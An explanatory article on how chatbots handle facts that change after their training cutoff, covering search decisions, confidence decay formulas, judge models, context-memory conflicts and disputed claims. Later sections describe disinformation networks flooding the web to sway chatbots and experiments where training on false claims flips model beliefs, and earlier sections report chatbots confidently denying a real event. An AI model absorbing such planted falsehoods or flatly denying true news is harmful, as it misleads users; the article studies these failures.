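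One edited version scored exactly the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as it had before editing, but its confidence had become much worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Random weight changes of a similar size had almost no effect. The edited version was also damaged in another way, as its perplexity had roughly tripled. When Anand gave it a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one together, its accuracy was 47.1 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the unedited model.

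## When should a model look a fact up instead of trusting its memory?

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. The raid was too recent to be in their training data, so both must have looked it up.

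*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behavior because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT decides when to search.

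One retest can't show why ChatGPT searched on January 5 but not on January 3. OpenAI may have adjusted what triggers a search, the larger volume of news may have triggered one, or the decision may vary from one attempt to the next. All three explanations concern the decision to search, not the age of the training data.

A search takes time and computing power, so chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need one. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent fewer resources on it. CJR reports no explanation from OpenAI.

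Perplexity's answer correctly stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but it also told the user, without evidence, that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. Training data contains no record of events after the cutoff, so the lack of a record is no reason to deny that one happened.

A user's question about an event is some evidence that the event happened. Suppose a model gives a 1 percent chance that the United States has captured Maduro since the model's training cutoff, and users are 100 times as likely to ask about the capture if it happened. Being asked about it then raises the chance to about 50 percent, which is a good reason to search.

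### How confidence should fall with age

The wording of most questions gives no hint that the answer may have changed. "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" reads the same before and after a new governor takes office, so a system needs another way to decide whether to look up the answer. It can use the age of the model's evidence together with the change rate, which is how many times per year the true answer to that kind of question changes.

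Let *r* be the change rate and *t* the number of years since the evidence ends. Divide *t* into *n* short periods. If changes come at random but at a steady average rate, each period has a chance of about *rt*/*n* of containing one, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*rt*), so

P(at least one change) = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

For an office that changes hands every four years on average, *r* is 0.25. Two years after the evidence ends, the chance of at least one change is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 percent. A model that was 95 percent confident when its evidence ended should now be about 58 percent confident (0.95 × 0.61). The table shows the same discount for other change rates.

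| Average time between changes | Confidence after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (a football coach, say) | 74% | 58% | 35% |
| 4 years | 84% | 74% | 58% |
| 20 years | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Never changes | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the earlier example of 100 office-holders, lowering every confidence by the same amount restored calibration but didn't help users decide which answers to check. The discount described here can help with that decision because it is larger for coaches than for facts that rarely change. Elbadry and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They calculated a score from past handovers, also assuming a constant rate, and it picked out changed facts better than any of the confidence methods, though their probe was better for deciding when to check.

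The model also needs the right starting date for this calculation. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, citing its system prompt, and declined to "state reliably" any later facts. Without a search, the same model gave another user news from as late as June 2025. For an office that changes hands every four years, using June 2024 instead of June 2025 as the cutoff would lower the model's confidence in March 2026 from 79 to 61 percent. A cutoff that is too late would make the model overconfident, and this error is easy to make because training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly.

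### Elections and reversals

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, but elections and term limits concentrate changes on known dates. Suppose Pennsylvania gets a new governor every eight years on average. In September 2022, the formula would have given Tom Wolf about a 4 percent chance of being replaced by late January 2023, but the state's term limit made his departure nearly certain.

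A system with access to the calendar can treat scheduled and unscheduled changes separately:

P(no change) = exp(−*r*₀*t*) × (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × …

Here *r*₀ is the rate of unscheduled departures, such as deaths and resignations, and each *q* is the chance that one scheduled election or term limit brings in someone new. For Wolf, *q*₁ was 1, so his chance of still being governor was zero. A governor at the start of a four-year term faces no scheduled change for the next two years. If 2 percent of governors leave early each year, the chance of a change in those two years is about 4 percent, while the simple formula gives 22 percent.

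Some facts also change back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, according to *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's page of instructions for a different model. If a model's information ended on June 11, its statement that Fable 5 was available would have been wrong from June 12 until July 1, then right again.

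The formula gives the chance of at least one change, so for facts like this it overstates the chance that the old answer is wrong. If an answer switches between two values at the same rate in both directions, the chance that the original answer is correct after *t* years is

½(1 + exp(−2*rt*)).

With one change every four years, this is 68 percent after two years, compared with 61 percent from the simple formula. Over a long period it approaches 50 percent instead of zero.

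### Predicting how long a fact will last

A system can use a list of past governors to calculate how often a governorship changes hands. Most questions have no such list, so the system has to use the question itself to estimate how often the answer changes.

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained versions of BERT, an older language model, to predict how long a fact would last. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement, one for a number and one for a unit of time. One version chose among 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. Most facts in the two question-answering datasets they used changed over months to decades.

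If the predicted duration *D* is an average, the change rate is 1/*D*. The formula lowers confidence gradually, which is better than trusting a fact until *D* has passed and then discarding it. With a four-year average, a model using that cutoff would still be 95 percent confident on the last day of the fourth year, when the formula gives about 35 percent. The prediction also covers the whole life of a fact, and part of that may already be over when the evidence ends. For example, a coach with a three-year contract may have only a few months left on it.

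*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions in several languages by whether they are "evergreen", meaning their answers are not expected to change. "Who is the president?" is not evergreen, but a question about the date of a historical event usually is. The annotators generally treated facts that had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years as established, and used common sense in doubtful cases. They thought nobody was likely to discover a new largest lake, but noted that the record for the largest known star had recently changed.

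This yes-or-no label is easy to use, but it treats a share price and a governorship the same because both can change. A week after its evidence ends, a model may still safely name a governor from memory, but its share prices are already too old to rely on. The change rate captures this difference.

The 20-to-30-year rule can also fail. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It stood for 27 years, until OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI on October 26, 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler ones within days.

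The hypothesis was always false, but "nobody has refuted it" was a correct answer until October, and a model with a June 2026 cutoff will probably still give it. The model may also cite the many results that use the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Those results remain valid, because each one only states what follows if the hypothesis is true, but they no longer give any reason to think that the problems are hard.

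An estimate based on past changes would not have helped, because zero changes in 27 years gives a change rate of zero and therefore no discount at all. A more cautious method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *T* years without a change, the chance of one in the next *t* years is then

*t* / (*T* + *t*).

For the hypothesis, six months after the evidence ends, this is 0.5/27.5, or about 2 percent. That is a better estimate than zero, but it barely lowers the model's confidence. It also assumes the old rate of discovery still holds, even though an AI system found this refutation. If AI is now settling old questions faster than people did, an estimate based on the record from before 2026 will be too low.

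### When a search is worth its cost

Even a 2 percent chance of error can justify a search if a mistake would be expensive. Let *e* be the chance that the model's answer from memory is wrong, *e*′ the chance that its answer after a search is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, and *s* the cost of searching. The model should search if

(*e* − *e*′) × *L* > *s*.

The rule includes *e*′ because a search can also fail. On the difficult news questions in *LiveNewsBench*, for example, GPT-5.2 got 26 percent wrong even with a search engine.

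Suppose a search costs two cents, including the user's time, and leaves a 1 percent chance of error. A user asks who wrote a famous novel. The model has a 2 percent chance of getting this wrong from memory, and a wrong answer would cost the user a dollar. Searching would reduce the average loss from errors by one cent, which is less than the search costs, so the model should answer from memory.

Suppose an assistant at a law firm asks a model who holds an office that changes hands every four years, and redoing a legal notice addressed to the wrong person would cost $500. Two years after its evidence ends, the model has about a 42 percent chance of being wrong. A search would lower that by 41 percentage points and save about $205 on average. If the evidence had ended only a month before the question, the chance of error would be about 7 percent, and a search would still save about $30 on average.

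These numbers are invented, but they don't need to be precise. For the two-year-old fact, a search is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than about five cents, so a model should nearly always look up an office-holder when its evidence is that old. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better test of the rule because the decision depends on who is asking. Someone with a casual interest might not need a search, but a researcher about to spend months on a paper that assumes the hypothesis certainly would.

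A model often can't tell who is asking. The same question about an office could come from a quiz player or a law firm, and a model that assumes it is talking to a quiz player will sometimes skip a two-cent search and make an expensive mistake. Companies also have a reason to make their models search too little, because they pay for the computing while their users bear most of the harm from a wrong answer.

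If the model can't search, it can still hedge its answer or decline to give one. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI only ranks the outcomes, but a developer could give a confident answer 1 if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer 0.8 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and declining 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) for a confident answer and 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) for a hedged one. Answering confidently is best when *p* is above about 88 percent, and declining is best when it is below about 38 percent. Under these scores, two years after its evidence ends, the model should hedge when it names the office-holder (58 percent) and decline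 to name the football coach (35 percent). Higher stakes would justify larger penalties for wrong answers, which would raise both thresholds.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 lists a knowledge cutoff and "rapidly changing circumstances" among the reasons for a model to be uncertain. Under the spec, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and more clearly when a mistake could cause serious harm. It should also try to find missing information in outside sources, such as the web, before asking the user.

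In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of a model that searches and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 with its date and source. It disapproves of one that presents the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as current, because that figure is probably out of date. The advice to search is sensible, but the example is odd because the two figures differ by 14 percent, far more than the population could plausibly have grown in about two years. Most of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting.

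In another example that OpenAI treats as acceptable, the model gives a baseball team's roster "as of August 2023" without searching, though rosters change often. OpenAI included the example to show how a model should work out which team the user means. Giving the date makes the answer honest, but an old roster is of little use to someone who wants the current one.

About ten weeks after OpenAI published this version of the document, ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its models don't yet fully follow it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help in cases like this one, where ChatGPT rejected a true premise because it had no record of the event.

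In the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone on the current date, which the prompt supplies. If a user asks about a current office-holder, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If Claude can't check a claim about an event after its training cutoff, it should neither confirm nor deny it. Under this rule, a model without web search would have told *Wired* that it didn't know whether the United States had captured Maduro.

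The instruction covers any knowledge that newer information could replace, but it doesn't mention how quickly facts change. A model that applies it too broadly could give the same warning about a governor's name whether its training data ended one month ago or two years ago. Users would then have little reason to take the warning more seriously after two years.

Developers can also put updates into the prompt. The November 9 prompt for Claude Opus 5 describes the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic tells Claude that it knows about these events only from the notice, that it should not deny them, and that it should check for newer information when it can search. Checking is useful because a notice can go out of date too.

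A developer can correct a few prominent facts in a model's prompt, but can't list every office that has changed hands. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president, partly because it had learned of his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

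These prompts reveal little about when Claude decides to search because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only a version for some chats with web search turned off. *PromptLayer's what we can learn from anthropics system prompt updates*, a software company's blog post, describes an earlier change in how Claude handled questions about current news. Older instructions had Claude mention its cutoff, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had it search automatically.

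Evidence that models now search more reliably is thin. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant gave better answers when it searched the web, but this doesn't show that the model searches when it should. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a measurement of how well its models decide when to search. One could test this by asking a model with search about facts that have changed since its cutoff and facts that have not. The test would count how often the model answers from memory when the fact has changed and how often it searches needlessly when the fact has not. The second count is needed because a model that searched for everything would never miss an update but would waste a great deal of time and money.

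## How can a model tell a real update from a false one?

A model usually can't tell a real update from a false one by the text alone, because a true report of a surprising event and an invented one can read the same. It has to consider how likely the change was beforehand, where the report came from, and whether independent sources confirm it. Current models do some of this, but they are also swayed by how a question is worded and how many times a claim appears, neither of which is good evidence that the claim is true.

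A model may reject a true update because it contradicts what the model learned in training, as ChatGPT did when it denied Maduro's capture. It may also accept a false update because the report is newer than anything in its training data. Making a model more likely to accept new reports means it will reject fewer true ones but accept more false ones. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, a model needs better evidence about each report or must make better use of the evidence it has.

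### What a report is worth

If 2 percent of governors leave office early each year, there is about a 1 percent chance that a governor in mid-term has left in the six months since a model's cutoff. Now the model finds a web page reporting that the governor has resigned. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | resigned) / P(report | still in office).

Suppose an unknown website is ten times as likely to report that the governor has resigned if it is true than if it is false. The report raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9 percent, so the model should still doubt the resignation. If two more websites of the same quality independently report it, each multiplies the odds by ten again, bringing them to 1,000:99, or 91 percent. The model should then probably believe it. A single notice from the governor's own office would also give 91 percent if it were 1,000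 times as likely to appear when the governor has resigned as when the governor has not.

The multiplication works only if the websites make their mistakes independently. A site that republishes the first report without checking it would have done so whether or not the governor had resigned, so its ratio is 1. A thousand such copies would leave the chance of a resignation at 9 percent. A model that counted two of them as separate reports would put it at 91 percent.

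Many real reports fall somewhere in between, because several outlets rely on one informant but each writes its own story. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) works out the exact odds for a model of this kind, in which each source stands behind several reports. Say that an informant is right 90 percent of the time and that each outlet gets the informant's account wrong 5 percent of the time. For one report, the ratio is

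(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.1.

Three agreeing outlets that share an informant give a ratio of 9.0. More outlets can't raise it above 9 (0.9/0.1), because the outlets can't be more reliable than their informant. Three outlets with separate informants give a ratio of about 232. If the chance of a resignation starts at 1 percent, it rises to 6 percent after one report, 8 percent after three reports from the same informant, and 70 percent after three from separate informants.

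Software has trouble telling these cases apart. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the usual programs for measuring text similarity rate independent reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report. Independent reports can be this similar because two reporters at the same press conference will write down the same facts. A system that discards near-duplicates may therefore throw away real confirmations, while one that keeps everything will count copies as confirmations. The paper's method looks for shared names and quotations to link a rewrite to its original.

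### Graders that overrule the answer key

Some of the clearest evidence that models reject new information comes from grading. Developers often have one model, called a judge, mark another model's answers against an answer key. The judge should follow the key even if it remembers something different. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers in the key with false ones to test whether 13 models would still follow it.

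Each question had one answer that matched the original key and one that matched the altered key, and the judge marked both answers against both keys. A judge that followed instructions would mark every match right and every mismatch wrong, while guessing would score 50 percent. In a random swap, the false answer in the altered key came from another question with the same type of answer, such as a person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable false answer. The table shows accuracy on FreshQA questions, first with the original key and then with the altered one.

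| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.0% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.1% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% → 70.3% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.1% → 69.7% | 98.9% → 97.2% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 97.7% → 93.9% | 98.8% → 98.9% |

Because the altered keys were false, GPT-4o's memory was often right, and its mistake was grading by memory when told to use the key. The 64.3 percent therefore doesn't show how often it would reject a real update. Random swaps are also much stranger than most updates. One made Joyce John II, who has no connection with football, the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. A new governor is normally another politician, so that update is closer to a plausible swap. GPT-4o lost 8.4 points on plausible swaps and 32.8 on random ones.

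When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the key, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges could follow a wrong key, and mostly departed from it when it contradicted their memory. The same problem would affect real updates, since a judge can't tell from memory alone whether a conflicting key is wrong or the world has changed. If a developer updates the key but keeps an old judge, the judge may mark some correct new answers wrong, and a model trained on those grades would learn to give the outdated answers.

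Reasoning helped Qwen3-30B a great deal, but asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its loss on plausible swaps from 8.4 to 2.1 points and raised its loss on random swaps from 32.8 to 35.0. This is fairly encouraging for handling real updates, since GPT-4o became more likely to accept a believable change but no more likely to accept an absurd one. A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced the loss on random swaps to 21.5 points. Larger judges were not reliably better than smaller ones.

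A judge without an answer key must rely on its memory or on a search. *SAGE* compared the two on FreshQA by checking each against grades from GPT-4, which had an answer key. When GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, it matched those grades 51 percent of the time from memory and 79 percent of the time with a web search. Some of the gain came from catching outdated answers. When asked where a yearly conference would take place, models often named an earlier location, and the search found the current one. On two other sets of questions, judges without search erred mostly by accepting false answers. Some approved a false answer to a question they could answer correctly themselves.

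### What decides between a document and memory

Researchers call a disagreement between a text in the prompt and a model's built-in knowledge a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final should accept a sentence about Spain's win, but not one claiming that London is the capital of Poland.

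Earlier studies of such conflicts seem to contradict one another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer about 47 percent of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they adopted the document's answer about 96 percent of the time. The results probably differ because of the quality of the documents. The 2021 researchers replaced one name in an existing passage, so the rest still fit the old answer, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout. The amount of text also matters. In a 2022 study, models shown 50 to 100 passages gave a memorized answer less than 3.6 percent of the time.

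Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have also been comparing three different situations. A model may simply receive a document with the question, it may have committed to an answer before the document arrives, or the task may specify which source to use. To compare them, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false sentence about each of 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column covers 100 of those facts, where the models were told to ignore the document.

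| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer nearly every time. (DeepSeek's 53 percent is low partly because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of those cases.) This instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study.

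Once a model had committed to an answer, it was less likely to abandon it if it knew the fact well. Claude switched to the false answer for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects and 72 percent of the most famous, judged by Wikipedia page views. Some of this deference was reasonable, since without a document the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. But GPT-5.5 deferred almost as often when it had been right. In a version of the test that only reminded it of its earlier answer, it gave up 98 percent of its correct answers.

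Wording unrelated to the evidence can affect a model's answer just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on false statements such as the one about Poland's capital. Changing only the form of the question, such as by starting it with "Of course", changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Placing the false statement in a coherent supporting passage made all 31 models more likely to adopt it. A model that accepts an update in one prompt may therefore reject the same update in another.

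None of these rates measures judgment. A model that follows every document will accept every real update and every false one. A more useful measure is the difference

P(accept | true update) − P(accept | false update).

One way to score how well a model tells real updates from false ones is to subtract the percentage of false updates it accepts from the percentage of true updates it accepts. A model that accepts 99 percent of both scores zero, while one that accepts 85 percent of true updates and 10 percent of false ones scores 75 points. Every document in Jeripity Venkata's study was false, so it measures only how often models accept false updates. Measuring both rates would require real updates from after a model's cutoff and equally believable false ones, in the same format and from the same kinds of sources.

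Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers could protect models by telling them to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. This would help with a false claim about who directed an old film, but it could do harm when a fact has changed, because the model would be checking the update against an outdated answer. How much a model should rely on its memory depends on how often that kind of fact changes. It should strongly doubt a document that says Poland has a new capital, since capitals almost never change, but not one that names a new governor two years after the training cutoff.

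It is unclear whether models already make this distinction. Lee and colleagues' judges lost less accuracy on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, which is the right pattern, but the small models in the *DYNAMICQA* experiment showed the opposite. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither used true updates.

### Chatbots and false news

Real falsehoods come with web pages, social media posts and sometimes fact checks, so tests on current news are closer to ordinary use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July, researchers put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots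 with web access.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. A response counted only if it challenged the claim at the start, included an accurate analysis of it, and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. It found that the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, though Google's debunked most of the stories while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

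Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses still gave useful context. A more basic limit is that every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied all surprising news would have scored perfectly. The same chatbot would have wrongly denied Maduro's capture.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact reported on a trial that shows how models' answers change as better information appears. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their fact check and again afterward. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some of the 39 errors involve several models, and Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error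 rate.

Many of the errors involved pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a broken aircraft window, then corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission after the fact check. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated both before and after the fact check.

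Grok made both mistakes in one case. It first repeated a false claim about something Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said. After Full Fact published its article, Grok withdrew the claim but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. He took office in January 2026, so this answer was probably outdated.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary chatbots. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. Google reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. The retest is weak evidence of how the website handles breaking news, because the fact checks were available by then.

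### How a correction channel lets in falsehoods

A model needs some way to receive corrections, or it will keep giving outdated answers. Corrections might come from a web search, a document from a user, a notice from the developer, further training, or an agent's own notes. In each case the model receives text along with some signs of whether to trust it, and anyone who can produce the same signs can get the model to accept a falsehood.

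A model might accept a report once ten websites carry it, but this rule is reliable only while nobody is trying to exploit it. If half of all true reports of a resignation reach ten sites but only 0.5 percent of false ones do, a true report is 100 times as likely to pass, and passing raises a 1 percent chance that the report is true to about 50 percent. If propagandists learn of the rule and get a quarter of all false reports onto ten sites, a true report is only twice as likely to pass, and the same coverage should raise the chance to only about 2 percent.

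A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's conclusion that the network aimed to influence chatbots more than to persuade readers directly.

Just after an event, few reliable reports exist to counter false ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a working paper had similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Web search makes chatbots more current but also exposes them to this problem. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), a NewsGuard audit that year found that chatbots had stopped declining to answer and had become more likely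 to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

Training on new information is riskier than searching for it, because a falsehood that enters the weights can reappear in answers to anyone. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers continued training Qwen 2.5 models on text with a growing share of false claims. The number of beliefs that flipped rose sharply with that share. A 2026 system by Metales and Grabenheinrich screened each new item with a judge model and several other checks before learning from it, but the trained model inherited the judge's errors.

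### Which checks are worth making?

A developer can have a model check who published a claim, when they published it, and whether anyone else confirmed it. Each check works better against some falsehoods than others.

The source of a claim already affects how models answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or product, such as a nationality. They named an invented source for each table and measured how far the model's answer shifted. All the models favored a named source over none, and 11 favored both government agencies and newspapers over either private individuals or social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent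 of the original preferences.

Preferring official sources in general is a crude guide, since governments or their allies spread all the false stories in NPR's test. A better method would weigh each publisher by how often its past reports on similar matters proved right. The name on a page can also be false. Lawfare warns that state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video impersonating the magazine. The system that fetches a page should therefore record which website it came from, so the model doesn't have to rely on the name in the text.

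A model that always prefers the newest of two conflicting reports would accept every new falsehood. Dates are more useful for checking whether two reports conflict at all. For example, a 2022 article naming Tom Wolf as governor and a 2023 article naming Josh Shapiro can both be right. Dates also reveal old material presented as new. In Full Fact's trial, four models mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one in May 2026, and Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Finding the earliest copy of each video would have revealed the error, but checking the date on the latest post would not.

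Independent confirmation is the hardest sign to fake, provided that the model traces each report back to the person, document or recording it relies on and counts all reports with the same origin as one. Someone spreading a false report could then publish thousands of pages repeating it without making it look better supported. But independent confirmation takes time, and a true report may have only one origin for the first few hours. Asking the model for a second look may also help. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when a user asks them to go back over the evidence and sources.

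If the evidence is still inconclusive, the model can report the conflict. Let *F* be the cost of accepting a falsehood, *R* the cost of rejecting a true update, and *p* the chance that the report is true. Accepting it is better than rejecting it if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If accepting a falsehood would be nine times as harmful as rejecting a truth, the model should accept a claim only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be true. Three independent reports of the governor's resignation would make it 91 percent likely, which is enough, but two would make it only 50 percent likely. At 50 percent, saying that the governor is still in office would be almost as misleading as announcing the resignation. The model should instead tell the user that two sites report a resignation, that the governor's office has not confirmed it, and that its own information is six months old.

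Many models don't withhold judgment unprompted when they can't tell which source is right. When Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting tables and added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked one of the tables, although nothing in the prompt showed which was right. Qwen2.5-7B gave the added option a probability of only 2 percent.

The warning also has to come early in the answer. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation of the story about the soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, after presenting the story as a magazine's reporting. ChatGPT did better when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It gave the user a good reason to doubt the figures by pointing out that they seemed to come from Chinese state media and allied accounts, not from an audited count.

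## How should a model judge claims that people dispute?

A model should first work out why people disagree, because the reason determines what a good answer looks like. It can give a probability for the cause of a plane crash, but a probability can't answer whether 16-year-olds should vote. Some disputed claims have a settled answer, and the model should just give it.

A model has to consider who disputes a claim and on what grounds, because its own uncertainty doesn't reliably show that a claim is disputed. In the *DYNAMICQA* experiment, only two of the three models gave clearly more varied answers when sampled on disputed facts. Planted stories can also make a settled matter look disputed.

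### Four reasons for disagreement

Sometimes the evidence is still coming in. On the day after a plane crash, investigators may have the flight recorder but no findings. A good answer gives a probability and a date, for example, "As of Tuesday evening, engine failure looks about 60 percent likely, but investigators have not yet published anything."

Experts can also disagree when they have the same evidence. Climate scientists have argued for decades about how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. A model that answers only "3°C" leaves out the upper end of that range, which matters most to anyone planning for a bad outcome.

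People may simply mean different things by the same words. In August 2026, President Trump said the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. As Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports, the government's own chatbot answered that federal health officials give doctors guidance and do not require 72 shots. It added that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered. The right count depends on whether someone is counting injections, doses or diseases, so a good answer gives the number for each meaning. (No definition rescues the word "requiring".)

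Other disputes are about values. Evidence can show how many 16-year-olds would vote, but not whether they should be allowed to. Here the model should describe the main positions and give reasons for each that its supporters would recognize as their own.

Many disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. In an argument about raising the minimum wage, economists can estimate how many jobs would be lost, and a model can give a range. Whether higher pay for some workers is worth that loss is a question of values. A model should separate the two questions, because treating the whole argument as a matter of opinion withholds evidence that people could use, and treating it all as economics presents a value judgment as a finding.

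### Scoring without a settled answer

Researchers can't measure calibration on questions with no settled answer, because it requires an answer key, but they can still score something else.

They can compare the model's answer with the spread of expert opinion. If *qᵢ* is the share of experts who give answer *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share that the model reports, one simple measure is

distance = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|.

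Suppose 60 percent of economists expect a policy to raise prices, 25 percent are unsure and 15 percent expect no effect. A model that reports 80, 10 and 10 percent is off by 20 points. This comparison tests whether the model can report what experts think, but the experts may all be wrong. The share of experts who favor an answer is not the probability that it is true. For example, ten experts may all favor an answer that each considers only 60 percent likely.

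Some disputes involve predictions that can be checked later. People who disagree about a tariff can agree on a question such as whether the official index of grocery prices will be higher in December 2027 than in December 2026. The model gives a probability now, and researchers compute its Brier score once the December 2027 index is published. Researchers have to wait for the result, and a dispute about values may never produce such a question.

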